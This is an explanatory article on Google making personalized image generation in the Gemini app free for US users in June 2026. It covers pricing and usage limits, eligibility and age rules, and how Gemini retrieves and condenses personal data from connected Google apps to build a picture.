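# Free personalized image generation in Google's Gemini app

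## Gemini, Personal Intelligence and the change of June 2026

On Monday 29 June 2026, Google made personalized image generation free in the United States. The feature had previously required a paid subscription. It is part of the Gemini app, Google's consumer chatbot, and makes a picture from a short request plus facts and photos from the user's Google account. Sharon (2026) announced the change in the blog post *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users*. The offer went to "all eligible users" in the country who agreed to connect their Google apps to Gemini.

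Sharon gave two sample prompts, "design my dream house" and "create an illustration of me and my favorite things". An ordinary image generator given the first prompt would not tailor the house to the user. Gemini fills in the details using tastes and habits learned from the connected apps. The second prompt also requires the user's likeness, which Gemini can get from pictures in Google Photos, so the user no longer has to upload one. Android Authority's *Gemini's smartest image feature is no longer locked behind a paywall* (2026) also suggests a dream living room, a perfect vacation and artwork about the user's hobbies.

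### The app and its paid plans

Google uses the name Gemini for both its AI models and the chatbot app through which the public uses them, on the web and on phones. The app had 900 million monthly users worldwide in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google makes Gemini’s personalized image generation free for all US users*. The June change covered only the United States, so The Next Web's suggestion that it reached "hundreds of millions" of people looks too high. Sharon gave no number for free users in the United States.

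The app is free to use, and three paid monthly plans, Google AI Plus, Pro and Ultra, raise the usage limits and add storage and other services. In May, according to The Decoder's *Google overhauls its AI subscriptions at I/O 2026 with three tiers* (2026), Plus cost $7.99 a month, Pro $19.99 and Ultra $99.99 or more. On 8 June, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Plus had dropped to $4.99, with twice the storage. All three plans included personalized images, so the lowest list price for the feature was about five dollars a month in the three weeks before Google made it free.

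Google has moved other features in the opposite direction, to more expensive plans. Sharma (2026), in *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change*, reported in October that Plus subscribers would lose the Pro models, Google's more capable ones, on 13 November unless they paid for the $19.99 plan.

### Personal Intelligence and the connected apps

Personal Intelligence is an optional feature that lets Gemini use a person's data from other Google services when it answers. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives an example. Josh Woodward, the Google vice president responsible for the app, was in line at a tire shop and did not know the tire size for his family's 2019 Honda minivan. Any chatbot could have looked up the size, but Gemini went on to suggest one option for daily driving and another for all-weather conditions, citing family road trips to Oklahoma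 that it had found in Google Photos. It also took the license plate number from a photo and helped identify the van's trim by searching Gmail.

The story is promotional, and one success doesn't show how often the feature works, but it illustrates the two jobs Google built Personal Intelligence to do. Gemini looks up single details, such as the plate number, and combines material from several places to suggest something that might suit the person, such as the tires. A request for a picture of "my favorite things" relies heavily on the second job, since few people have a list of their favorite things in an email.

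Gemini could already search a user's Gmail or Google Photos before January, if the user allowed it. According to Google's help page, Personal Intelligence also relates information in one app to information in another.

The services that a user has allowed Gemini to read are the connected apps. Google's help page lists four, and some of the names cover more than a reader would guess:

- Google Workspace takes in Calendar and Drive as well as Gmail.
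- Google Photos means the user's photos and videos, and also "insights derived from these".
- Search services takes in saved data from Maps and Shopping along with Search.
- YouTube means the user's YouTube history.

Sharon's June post mentions Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. Those are examples, and a good deal of other data comes along with them.

Every connection is off until the user turns it on. After that, according to Google's product page *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini checks for each prompt whether the user's past chats, saved instructions or connected apps could help it answer.

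### Nano Banana

Nano Banana is Google's name for the Gemini family's image models, which create and edit pictures. According to Raisinghani's *Nano Banana 2* (2026), the original model came out in August 2025 and Nano Banana Pro followed in November. Nano Banana 2, also called Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, arrived on 26 February 2026 as a faster model with many of Pro's abilities, and Google made it the app's standard image model the same day. Free users got it too, with images at 1K resolution, compared with 2K for subscribers, according to Google's *Introducing Nano Banana 2 in the Gemini app* (2026).

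Neither February post mentions personal data. Nano Banana 2 works from the text of a prompt, any pictures included with it and what it can find on the web. In February, a user who wanted a picture of a particular person's life still had to supply the details.

### From January to June

Google brought Personal Intelligence and Nano Banana together over five and a half months.

- 14 January: Google launched Personal Intelligence as a beta, or trial version, for Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. Plus subscribers had to wait.
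- 26 February: Google released Nano Banana 2 to free and paying users alike.
- 17 March: Google began to offer Personal Intelligence to free users of the app in the United States, as it announced in Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026). The company's round-up for the month, Google's *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop* (2026), already described it as free for all US users.
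- 16 April: Google connected Personal Intelligence to Nano Banana 2 for Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. Animish Sivaramakrishnan and David Sharon, the latter also the author of the June post, announced it in Google's *New ways to create personalized images in the Gemini app*.
- 29 June: Google dropped the subscription requirement. Android Authority reported that the rollout would take some weeks.

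While Personal Intelligence still required a paid plan, Google's help page listed image generation among the places where the feature did not work, along with live voice chats and Gems (customized versions of the chatbot). This did not change when Google extended Personal Intelligence to free users on 17 March. At the start of April, a free user could ask for book recommendations based on years of email and could ask for a picture, but Gemini did not use the email to make the picture. Google connected the two features for subscribers on 16 April and for other eligible US users on 29 June. Sharon described no new model or method in June, and free users already had both features separately.

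Press accounts differ on who had the feature in the spring. Engadget's *Google expands personalized intelligence to Gemini app image creation* lists only Pro and Ultra subscribers, but Plus subscribers had it too, according to Google's own April post and Android Authority. This makes the June change look smaller, because the feature was already available on a five-dollar plan as well as a twenty-dollar one.

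The move to free access was expected, since Woodward had written in January that Google was starting with a limited group to learn and that the free tier would come later. Personal Intelligence then reached free users about nine weeks after the first subscribers, while personalized images took between ten and eleven weeks.

### One request made two ways

*Gemini тепер безкоштовно робить персональні зображення для користувачів із США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, illustrates what was new in April by comparing two wordings of the same illustration prompt, one for the old method and one for the new.

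Under the old method, a user who wants an illustration of "me and my favorite things" has to name those things, such as coffee and baking. The user also has to find a decent picture of themselves in Google Photos, download it and upload it to Gemini. Nano Banana 2 uses the picture as a reference photo, an existing image that shows the model what someone or something looks like.

Under the new method, the user types the request without listing their favorite things, and Gemini looks for those in the connected apps. It finds the user's face in Google Photos, where users can label the people and pets in their pictures, and picks a reference photo without asking. The labels also let users request images of other people. One of Google's April examples is "create a claymation image of me and my family enjoying our favorite activity". To do this by hand, the user would have to provide pictures of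 every family member and decide which activity was the favorite.

Ars Technica's *Gemini can now create personalized AI images* (2026) concluded that the change streamlines an existing workflow. This seems right as a description of the pictures. Anyone willing to type and upload could get much the same illustration before April, and Google did not claim that Personal Intelligence improves the quality of Nano Banana 2's images.

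The short prompt did shift the choice of photo and personal details from the user to Gemini, though. A user who uploads a photo or writes out their interests knows what Gemini was given. With the short prompt, Gemini selects both, and the user learns of the selection from the result. Sivaramakrishnan and Sharon conceded that Gemini might not pick the photo or detail the user had in mind on the first try. They said the user can tell Gemini what was wrong and try again, or press a "+" button to choose a different reference photo. A "Sources" button shows which picture Gemini selected. These remedies are available only after the first image is made, and they depend on the user noticing a mistake. A user would easily notice a stranger's face in a family portrait but might overlook a hobby they gave up years ago.

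The new method also needed no new setup from subscribers who had already linked their apps. Google told them in April that their personal context was ready for use in images. A subscriber who had connected Gmail and Google Photos in January to get better answers about travel or tires, for example, could make personalized images without changing anything.

### Limits, errors and safeguards

Sharon's June post gives few details about the terms of the free version and no usage limit. The Next Web reported, citing Google, that free users get a limited quota and then revert to the original Nano Banana model. That may be true, but Sharon did not mention it, and the article is unreliable on other details. It dates the announcement to a Sunday and says the price of Ultra fell from $250 to $100. Google (2026) explained in May that the $250 plan had dropped to $200 and that the $100 plan was a new,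 smaller one.

The app may not have a fixed limit on the number of pictures. In the same May update, Google replaced the app's daily prompt limits with limits based on computing power. How much of the allowance a request uses depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features involved and the length of the chat. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly cap. Google says Plus has twice the free limit, and the two Ultra plans have five and twenty times the limit of Pro. Without the size of the free allowance, these limits can't be converted into a number of pictures.

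Google said less about errors as the audience grew. Woodward's January post describes known mistakes, including wrong guesses about a user's interests and trouble with changes such as a divorce. The April post mentions that Gemini can pick the wrong photo. In June, when the feature went to people who had never paid for it and might know less about it, Sharon did not mention mistakes. None of the three posts gives an error rate, such as how often Gemini picks the wrong person or interest, though Google may well have measured this during ten weeks of use by subscribers.

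Sharon also announced no new safeguard for the larger group. The post repeats the terms given in January and April, under which connecting apps is opt-in and users can change their settings at any time. The post is short and promotional, so Google may have added safeguards that it doesn't mention. For example, it omits the "Sources" button, which The Next Web still described as part of the feature. Sharon also left out Google's assurance, given in January, March and April, that it does not train its models "directly" on a user's photo library. Android Authority included that assurance in its report the same day.

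## What "free" and "eligible" mean

"Free" in the June announcement means a user doesn't need a subscription. Free users still have a usage limit and get smaller downloads than subscribers. Sharon left the definition of "eligible" to a linked help page. The best reading of Google's rules is that an eligible user is an adult in the United States who uses a personal Google account and has turned on several settings.

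### How many pictures a free user can make

On 17 May, Google replaced adults' daily image limits with the allowance based on computing power, which covers images and everything else a person does in the app. Google warned that images, video and music use more of this allowance than ordinary requests. In April, free users had been allowed up to 20 images a day with Nano Banana 2, including edits.

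Google's current price page, *Get more out of Gemini*, gives the limits for paid plans as multiples of other plans' limits. The table converts them all to multiples of the free plan's limits and lists them beside the old daily counts.

| Plan | Monthly price, December 2026 | Allowance relative to free | Images per day before 17 May | Images per week at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 1 | 20 | 140 |
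| Plus | $4.99 | 2 | 50 | 350 |
| Pro | $19.99 | 4 | 100 | 700 |
| Ultra (smaller) | $99.99 | 20 | plan did not exist | – |
| Ultra (larger) | $199.99 | 80 | 1,000 | 7,000 |

A Pro subscriber can now make about four times as many pictures a week as a free user, if both use the app only for pictures. Under the old counts, it was five times as many. Google has not said that the free allowance still covers 140 images a week, but if it does, Pro would cover 560.

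For most free users, 140 is probably too high. Long chats now use up the same allowance, so someone who uses half of it on homework or travel plans has only half left for pictures. Corrections use it up too. If Gemini picks the wrong photo or hobby and the user needs three attempts for each good picture, 140 images include only about 47 good ones. Unlike the daily counts, the weekly cap also lets a keen user run out early in the week and have to wait.

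9to5Google (2026) reported in the week of the change that existing users seemed unhappy with the new limits. It quoted Google's reason for the change, that a simple text prompt uses far less computing power than a complex video or coding prompt. *Google adjusts Gemini's new usage limits in response to complaints* (9to5Google, 2026) reports that within about a week Google was responding to "feedback about hitting limits too quickly". One fix was to cap how much of the allowance a single prompt could use with Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Google's most capable general model in the app. Google also planned to sell extra usage, and the December price page offers AI credits for this purpose.

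In April, Google reserved the right to change limits without notice and, when the service is busy, to cut them first for people without a Pro or Ultra plan. That includes both free users and Plus subscribers.

Picture quality also depends on the plan. A free user's 1K download is roughly a thousand pixels along a side, which is fine on a phone but would look soft in a large print. Subscribers can also have Nano Banana Pro redo a picture, according to Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, a help page from April. PhoneArena's *Google just unlocked one of its most popular creative tools for free* described the same difference between free and paid plans in June.

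The Next Web's report that free users eventually drop back to the original Nano Banana model may come from a misread footnote. In May, Google said in a footnote on its limits page that requests would switch to the older model once a user reached the Nano Banana Pro limit. Free users had no Nano Banana Pro allowance in the app, so the footnote did not apply to them.

Plus is better value than Pro for someone who only wants more pictures. Plus costs about $2.50 a month for each allowance the size of the free one, while Pro costs about $5. Pro subscribers are also paying for storage, stronger chat models and other services.

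### Who is eligible

The fullest list of conditions is on the help page for Personal Intelligence as it stood in March, before the feature worked with images. Google required a user to:

- be 18 or over and in the United States;
- sign in with a personal Google Account, since work, school and supervised accounts did not qualify;
- leave on Keep Activity, the setting that saves Gemini chats to the account;
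- use Gemini in English;
- have a paid plan.

Google has since dropped the last condition and apparently the language rule. According to Engadget, Google said the image feature would work for US users in any language Gemini supports, including Spanish, Korean and Arabic.

Each data source has its own conditions. Gemini can use YouTube activity only if YouTube History is on, and Search services only if Web & App Activity is on. Gmail and the rest of Workspace require "smart features", a setting that lets other Google products use Workspace data. Google Photos has the most conditions. The user has to turn on Face Groups, which sorts pictures by the faces in them, select their own face, and let Google Photos estimate where a picture was taken if the location is missing.

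An adult with YouTube History off can therefore still get personalized pictures, but Gemini won't use anything from YouTube to make them. With Face Groups off, Gemini could still design a dream house from Gmail and Search data, but it could not get the user's face from Google Photos. Turning Keep Activity off disables the whole feature.

### Is the minimum age 13 or 18?

Press reports from June differ on the minimum age. The Next Web and Thurrott's *Google Expands Gemini Personalized Image Creation* both reported that users could generate personalized images from age 13 and edit them from age 18. Engadget wrote that, "as best we can tell", the feature was for people 18 or older, and PhoneArena also gave 18. Sharon's post does not mention an age.

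Perhaps 13 is the minimum age for ordinary image generation, and two outlets applied it to the personalized kind. Google's April help page for images doesn't support this, at least for personal accounts. It bars anyone under 18 from generating images with a personal account and from editing images with any account.

The reported split fits the rules for school accounts better. In December 2025, Google opened image generation to Workspace users of every age (*Users of all ages can now generate images in the Gemini app*, 2025). Those under 18 could ask for changes in a follow-up message but could not edit a picture directly. Thirteen is also the usual minimum age for the app under Google's general rules. The two outlets may have combined these rules, or Google may have relaxed its rule for personal accounts between April and June. Neither outlet gives a source for the ages, though Thurrott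 refers readers to Google's support site.

Either way, the lower age limit is hard to apply to personalized images. They depend on Personal Intelligence, which Google limited to adults. School accounts are the clearest case of teenagers being able to generate images, and those accounts cannot use Personal Intelligence. Google's help page also counts making a new picture from uploaded photos as editing. Making a portrait from a reference photo in Google Photos is very similar, so a minimum age of 18 for editing would arguably rule it out for a 16-year-old anyway. The evidence favors 18, and only a newer Google page that names the personalized feature would overturn that.

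### Four hard cases

A 16-year-old does not qualify for personalized image generation on a personal account. With a school account, the same student may be able to ask Gemini for a picture of a cell for a biology project, one of Google's examples, but Gemini will not use the student's email or photo library to make it.

Someone with only a work account is also excluded, even if the employer pays for Gemini. When Personal Intelligence launched in January, Google's *Release Notes* (2026) described it as "not yet available" to Workspace business and education plans. An employee who also has a personal account can use that instead, but the pictures will reflect the data in that account, not the employee's work email or calendar.

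Adults in Illinois and Texas do not get the more distinctive part of the feature. Engadget reported that Gemini cannot connect to Google Photos there because of state privacy laws. Gemini can still draw on Gmail, YouTube and Search, so "design my dream house" should work much as it does elsewhere. For "me and my favorite things", users would have to upload a photo by hand, as everyone did before April. Sharon's post says all eligible US users can have the feature and does not mention the two states.

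The rules are least clear for US users travelling in Europe. In March, Google required users to be "in the US", which suggests that the feature stops working abroad. Engadget instead understood the rule to depend on where the person created the account, in which case travelling would make no difference. Google's Ultra subscribers can't use the plan while visiting a country where it isn't offered. If Google treats Personal Intelligence the same way, US users would lose personalized images in Europe and get them back at home. That seems more likely, but the Ultra rule is about a subscription and may not apply here.

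### Where the feature was available by December 2026

Personal Intelligence spread faster than the image feature built on it, and news about the two is easy to confuse. The March expansion in the United States also included both Gemini in the Chrome browser and AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google Search, according to MacRumors' *Google's Personal Intelligence Now Rolling Out to Free Gemini Users* (2026). In April, Android Authority reported a global expansion that excluded Europe and would reach free users outside the United States within weeks. Google (2026) announced the Malaysian launch that month, and by August it was advertising Personal Intelligence to eligible users in Canada.

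None of those announcements shows that users in Malaysia or Canada can make personalized images. The Next Web reported that Google had extended the image feature to India and Japan before June. That may be right, but the outlet got other details of the same story wrong, and Sharon's announcement covers only the United States. So a free user in India might have personalized answers but not personalized images.

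It is also unclear whether the feature is available in Chrome. When the image feature launched in April, Quartz (2026) reported that Google planned to bring it to Gemini in Chrome on desktop computers in the coming weeks. Google's release notes up to the end of July don't mention this, but they don't mention the June change either, so Google may have added the feature to Chrome without listing it.

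The Next Web's *Google gives Gemini image generation that knows your life* reported in April that the feature had launched without Europe, and the same outlet wrote in June that Google had still not added Europe to Personal Intelligence. It suggested that Google expected trouble under European privacy law and the EU's AI Act. A quiet European launch in the autumn looks unlikely given how Google has handled Tasks, another feature, which carries out errands such as bookings and phone calls to businesses. *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) reported on 3 December that Google had expanded Tasks from six countries to 184 more markets, again without Europe. A Google representative told Simons's outlet that the team was working on it.

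### Why Google dropped the price

Google has not given a commercial reason for the change. Sharon's post presents it as a convenience that lets users spend less time explaining themselves and more time creating. Woodward promised a later free release in the January post but didn't explain what the company expected to gain.

According to The Next Web, Google gives features away to enlarge its audience, then sells higher limits and exclusive features to the heaviest users. The timing fits this explanation, since Google moved to a shared allowance in May and made personalized images free in June. Under a shared allowance, a new feature does not increase the maximum computing power a free user can consume, but it gives that user another reason to reach the limit, at which point Google can offer a bigger plan or credits. This link is an inference from the order of events, and Google may have made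 the two decisions separately.

Google's handling of other features suggests the same thing. Tasks, then called Gemini Spark, launched in May for testers and subscribers to Ultra, the most expensive plan, and reached free users by December. Over the same months, Google decided to remove its more capable Pro models from the cheapest paid plan. The company seems willing to offer Gemini's features for free while charging for heavier use and stronger models.

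The app's size helps explain why a free release would be attractive. A feature that requires a subscription reaches only a fraction of the app's 900 million monthly users, a figure Google gave at its I/O conference in May. That figure includes people who used the app for any purpose, so it can't be used to work out how many were eligible Americans, how many of those had connected their apps or how many wanted pictures of themselves. In an informal PhoneArena poll, half of the 28 respondents chose answers that kept their data away from Gemini. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but being free is clearly not enough to persuade everyone.

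The other motive observers suggest is competition. Google could no longer easily charge for image generation alone, since OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's image generator to free users in the spring of 2025. The Next Web and PhoneArena argue that Google's advantage is the personal data it already holds across Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. PhoneArena goes further and writes that ChatGPT has no information about its users unless they spell it out.

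Other AI apps also store information about their users, and in March Google released a tool for importing preferences and chat history from them into Gemini. Apple's free Image Playground app, which reached iPhones in December 2024, does part of what Gemini does, since it can draw a person using pictures from the phone's photo library. Google's lead is in combining a likeness with years of email, searches and viewing history. Those records also matter to its advertising business, which may give the company another reason to want more people to connect their apps.

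## How Gemini selects personal information for a picture

A user who connects Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search gives Gemini access to far more material than it can use for one picture, and most of it is irrelevant. For example, before Nano Banana 2 can draw a family's favorite activity, Gemini has to identify the family members and what they like doing from an account that may hold fifteen years of email and photos.

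*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Gemini selects personal information. The paper dates from January, before Personal Intelligence worked with images, and its main example is about restaurants. Venkatachary mentions pictures only to say that showing a user a specific photo or generating a visual summary carried extra risks of inaccuracy, and that Google was still testing such outputs. Google has not published a comparable account for pictures, but its help pages and April announcement cover several of the steps.

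### Why Gemini can't read the whole account

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can work with at once. The request, the earlier messages in the chat and any personal data the system adds must all fit within it. An email outside the window can't affect the answer, however relevant it is.

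Gemini 3, Google's leading model family in January, has a window of 1 million tokens, or about 750,000 words. An old email account can easily exceed that. Suppose someone has kept 40,000 emails, with an average length of 300 tokens:

40,000 × 300 = 12,000,000 tokens

The emails alone would take up twelve times the window, so Gemini could read only about 3,300 of them even if the window held nothing else. If the same person also has 20,000 photos at 1,000 tokens each, the photos add another 20 million tokens, and the window has room for about 3% of the emails and photos combined. These figures are only illustrative, but Venkatachary writes that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed the window by "orders of magnitude", which would mean a hundred times or more.

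A larger context window would have limited benefit. Processing millions of tokens for every request would be slow and expensive, and thousands of irrelevant emails could make the model less likely to use the few that matter.

### How Gemini searches the connected apps

Gemini first decides whether a request needs personal data. "Design my dream house" does because the result depends on the user's tastes, while "Create an image of a dog riding a surfboard", one of Google's sample prompts for ordinary image generation, does not. According to Venkatachary, Gemini answers general questions faster than personal ones, for which the app may show the word "Personalizing" while the user waits.

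If personal data would help, Gemini makes tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from a model to other software, such as a search of Gmail for hotel bookings in the next month. The software runs the search and returns the results, and the model can read them and search again. Google built a new system, the Personal Intelligence engine, to connect the model to the user's data.

In Venkatachary's example, a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The request doesn't name the hotel, so Gemini looks for the trip in recent emails. It also looks for past restaurant reservations to learn what the user likes, and can consider the flight's arrival time and the user's saved places. A large part of the task is choosing the right searches, because a single search for "restaurants near my hotel" would probably miss most of this information. For example, an email confirming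 a room might not mention restaurants.

Venkatachary adds that the engine builds on Google's research on dense retrieval, which searches by meaning instead of by exact words. A trained model turns each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often hundreds or thousands long. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A dense retrieval system makes an embedding of every item in advance, makes another of the search query, and returns the items whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A search for "camping trip" can then find an email with the subject line "Your pitch by the lake is confirmed", even though they share no words.

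The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query with embedding q and an item with embedding d, it is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Multiplying each number in q by the number in the same position in d and adding up the results gives the top of the fraction. The bottom is the length of q times the length of d, with each list pictured as an arrow. Dividing by the lengths means that only the arrows' directions affect the score. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

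In a toy example with two numbers per embedding, the query "camping trip" is (3, 4), the campsite email is (4, 3) and a dentist's bill is (4, −3). All three have length 5. The campsite email scores (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96 and the dentist's bill scores (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0, so the system ranks the campsite email first.

The same method can find photos, either by using a model that embeds images and text together or by searching written descriptions of the photos. Google Photos has such descriptions for at least some pictures. According to Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, the data that accompanies a user's feedback can include AI-generated text about what is happening in a photo, along with its time, location and the faces in it.

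This is the general method, but Google has not published its own ranking rule, so outsiders don't know whether Gemini uses cosine similarity on Gmail, or how much it favors recent items or exact keyword matches. The gallery app may rank photos, since results come straight from that app when a user asks Gemini to find pictures, according to Google's *Search for your photos, videos & more with Gemini Apps*. That page is about finding photos, and Gemini may handle reference photos differently.

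Google has disclosed more about how search works inside Google Photos. In 2024, Google's *Ask Photos* described a feature that answers questions about a user's library. The feature plans a search, then looks for people, places and dates as well as looser ideas such as "themed birthday party". A Gemini model analyzes the results and chooses which photos to return. Personal Intelligence follows much the same steps across more apps.

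### Fitting the results into the window

Even a good search can return too much information. Google addresses this with context packing, which Venkatachary describes as identifying the appropriate pieces of information and synthesizing them into the model's working memory.

Selection is a budget problem. Give each item a relevance score r and a length l in tokens, and let B be the number of tokens available. The system wants the set of items with

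the largest possible sum of r, provided that the sum of l is at most B.

Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem. The best set does not always include the most relevant item, as an example with a budget of 1,000 tokens shows.

| Item | Relevance | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Long email thread planning a camping trip | 0.9 | 900 |
| Campsite confirmation | 0.8 | 500 |
| Receipt for a tent | 0.7 | 400 |

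If the system takes the most relevant item first, it picks the thread, which uses 900 tokens and leaves no room for either of the others, so the total relevance is 0.9. The confirmation and the receipt together also use 900 tokens, but their total relevance is 1.5.

Condensing the thread improves on both. If a model reduces it to a 100-token summary, all three items fit exactly and the total rises to 2.4, provided the summary keeps what made the thread relevant. Google's June help page, *About personalization with Connected Apps*, explains that when an email is brief or especially relevant, the "summary" may be the email itself.

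The formula is too simple because it adds up the scores as if each item were independent of the rest. Ten confirmations from the same campsite would all score highly, though the tenth would add almost no new information. A practical system would need to penalize repetition. It would also need a minimum score to avoid filling leftover space with irrelevant items. Google has not said how it handles either problem.

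Gemini may condense some of the personal information before the user asks for anything. Google says on its June help page that it uses connected data to create "personal insights" about the user and the people in the user's life. It also warns that Gemini may take days to reflect data that someone deletes or updates in a connected app. The delay suggests that Gemini works partly from stored copies or earlier conclusions, since searching the live account each time would presumably reflect the change immediately. Google doesn't explain the cause.

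### One request from start to finish

This example uses Google's April prompt, "create a claymation image of me and my family enjoying our favorite activity". Claymation is animation with clay figures. The hypothetical user, Maya, lives with her husband, Tom, and their two children. The table separates the steps Google has described from those outsiders have to infer from its account of related features.

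| Step | Documented by Google | Reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that the request needs personal data | Gemini makes this check | How it applies to this prompt |
| Find "me" | The user's own face label in Google Photos | – |
| Find "my family" | Face labels and saved relationships | Who counts as family |
| Infer the activity | Google infers interests from connected data | The searches and how Gemini weighs the results |
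| Choose reference photos | Gemini selects a photo automatically | The criteria |
| Write the full instruction | – | The whole step |
| Make the image | Nano Banana 2 does this | – |

The first step is easy here, since "me", "my family" and "our favorite activity" all refer to facts that are missing from the prompt.

Gemini uses Face Groups to find Maya. According to Google's *Set up and manage your face groups*, Google Photos detects whether a picture contains a face, then makes a "face model" that represents the face as numbers. It compares these numbers across pictures and groups faces that are similar enough to belong to the same person. It can also use clothing and the time between photos to add pictures in which the person's face isn't visible. Maya selected her own face during setup, so "me" refers to her face group.

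In April, Google spokesperson Elijah Lawal told The Verge that the image feature identifies the user, friends and family from labels in Google Photos, and that Nano Banana 2 then creates the image.

"My family" is harder, because the label "Tom" doesn't identify Tom as Maya's husband. Users can add that information when they set up Google Photos' question-answering feature, by marking a person as Mom, Spouse, Sibling or another relation, according to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*. Gemini can search for photos by these saved relationships. If Maya has entered only names, Gemini has to rely on other evidence. It does infer users' relationships to the people in their photos, according to Google's June help page.

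Even with correct labels, "family" is ambiguous. It might include Maya's mother, who lives an hour away but appears in every birthday photo, and perhaps the dog, since Face Groups covers pets. Google has given no rule for such cases. Maya could avoid this by asking for "me, Tom and the kids".

The family's favorite activity is probably not written down anywhere. A direct search for "favorite activity" would find text that resembles those words, such as a customer survey, and similarity scores don't measure how often a family does something. Gemini more likely tries several searches, perhaps for outdoor family photos, sports bookings and tickets. If it finds fourteen campsite confirmations in Gmail, pictures of tents from six summers and two bowling alley receipts, camping would be a reasonable guess. The family may play board games every week and enjoy them more, but people tend not to book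 or photograph board games, so the account would contain little evidence of them.

Context packing matters here because the fourteen confirmations, at 300 tokens each, take up 4,200 tokens. "The family camps most summers, usually by a lake" takes up about a dozen and is enough information for the picture. Gemini might also have stored a conclusion like this before Maya typed the prompt, in which case it could skip most of the searching.

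Next, Gemini needs reference photos, but Google does not say how the app chooses them. A clear, recent, front-facing picture would be the obvious choice for a portrait of one person. For a picture of four people, Gemini could use a single group photo, which shows their relative heights but makes each face small, or a separate photo of each person. Nano Banana 2 can work from several images at once, according to Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, so both are possible.

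Children are especially hard to identify because their faces change as they grow. Google Photos sometimes puts the same person in more than one face group, and users have to merge the groups themselves. If Maya's son has one group as a toddler and another as a ten-year-old, and only the toddler group is labeled with his name, Gemini could easily choose a toddler photo for a picture of the family today.

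Finally, the image model needs an instruction more specific than Maya's. Google advises people who write their own prompts to state the style and describe the subject, what the subject is doing and the setting. An instruction that followed this advice might read: "A claymation scene of two adults and two children toasting marshmallows at a campfire, with a lake and an orange tent behind them. Match each figure's face to the attached photos." The style comes from Maya's prompt, the campfire from the inference about camping and the faces from Google Photos. The tent's color could come from a photo or be invented.

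Gemini may not write such an instruction. In April, Google described the feature as integrating personal context "directly with Nano Banana 2", which could mean that the image model itself receives the condensed facts and determines the scene from them. That design could send the image model more personal data, including details that never appear in the picture, whereas a written instruction might contain only one sentence about camping.

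Google demonstrated the feature by using the same prompt in different accounts, and 9to5Google published the examples. The prompt included an added sentence asking for the family to stand in the center and stare straight forward, so the people and the activity could vary between accounts but the pose was fixed. If a user leaves out that sentence, Gemini chooses the pose too.

### Checking and correcting the result

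Once Maya has her picture, she can check the reference photo with the "Sources" button. If Tom looks wrong, she can see whether Gemini used a ten-year-old photo or a picture of Tom's brother. If the photo is a good one of Tom, the error probably happened when Nano Banana 2 drew him.

Google's description of the button mentions only the photo. To find out why the family is camping, Maya can ask Gemini in the chat what information it used. On its product page, Google promises only that Gemini will "try" to reference or explain its sources, and says that the user can ask for more if it doesn't. The explanation is weaker evidence than a display of the photo itself, because the model generates it and could leave out an email that mattered or give a plausible but wrong reason.

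Maya can swap the reference photo with the "+" button, which may fix a face but will not change the activity. To change the activity, she can correct Gemini in words, for example "we prefer board games". If she wants the correction to last, she can phrase it as something to remember, as in Woodward's example, "Remember, I prefer window seats". Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini sometimes misses earlier corrections, so she may have to repeat it. Some users can also review and change a "memory summary", according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October.

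If the error comes from a label, Maya has to fix it in Google Photos, because Gemini can't add labels there. She can take a picture out of the wrong face group or merge two groups that show the same person, though she can't undo a merge. If she chose the wrong face as her own, she can change that too, as Google's *Label your face group* explains. Fixing the labels should help more than correcting one picture at a time, since every later request for a family picture depends on them. The changes may take days to affect Gemini, so a second attempt five minutes later could repeat the mistake.

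Maya can also ask Gemini not to use her personal data. Google's March help page describes "Try without personalization", which regenerates a response, and a switch in the Tools menu that turns Personal Intelligence off for one chat. The page predates personalized images, so the regeneration option may not appear under every picture. If Maya turns Personal Intelligence off partway through a chat, Gemini can still use what came earlier in that chat. It is on again by default when she starts a new chat.

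Comparing personalized and impersonal pictures for "design my dream house" gives some idea of what the personal data contributed. An impersonal version is of little use for the family prompt, since it would show four strangers. One comparison is not enough, because an image model usually produces a different picture each time, even from the same instructions. If all five personalized houses have a music room and none of the ordinary ones do, Gemini has probably inferred that the user plays an instrument.

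To remove a fact altogether, Google tells users to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from. If they do only one of these, Gemini may still find the fact in the remaining source. A user who wants Gemini to forget a hobby mentioned in Gmail therefore has to disconnect all of Google Workspace or find and delete the emails that mention it.

### How retrieval differs from training

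Apart from preparation such as grouping faces and storing insights, the steps described so far happen when the user makes a request. In this process, which engineers call retrieval, the system fetches personal data and places it in the context window, and the model uses it to produce one response. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input, do not change.

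Developers train the model by running many examples through it and adjusting its parameters so that its responses improve. These changes affect everyone who uses the model.

In January, Woodward used the minivan story to explain the difference between training on personal data and referencing it. Gemini referenced the photo of the license plate to answer, Woodward wrote, but Google did not directly train the model on it. Google trains the model to look up a plate number when someone asks for one, and the number stays in the user's account until then.

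Gemini can likewise use Tom's photo in Maya's picture without any change to the model, and in a new chat it would have to fetch a photo of Tom again. Another user who asks for a family picture gets no access to Maya's library. If Maya disconnects Google Photos, Gemini can no longer search her library to make new pictures, though her old chats remain. Disconnecting the app would not reverse any training already done.

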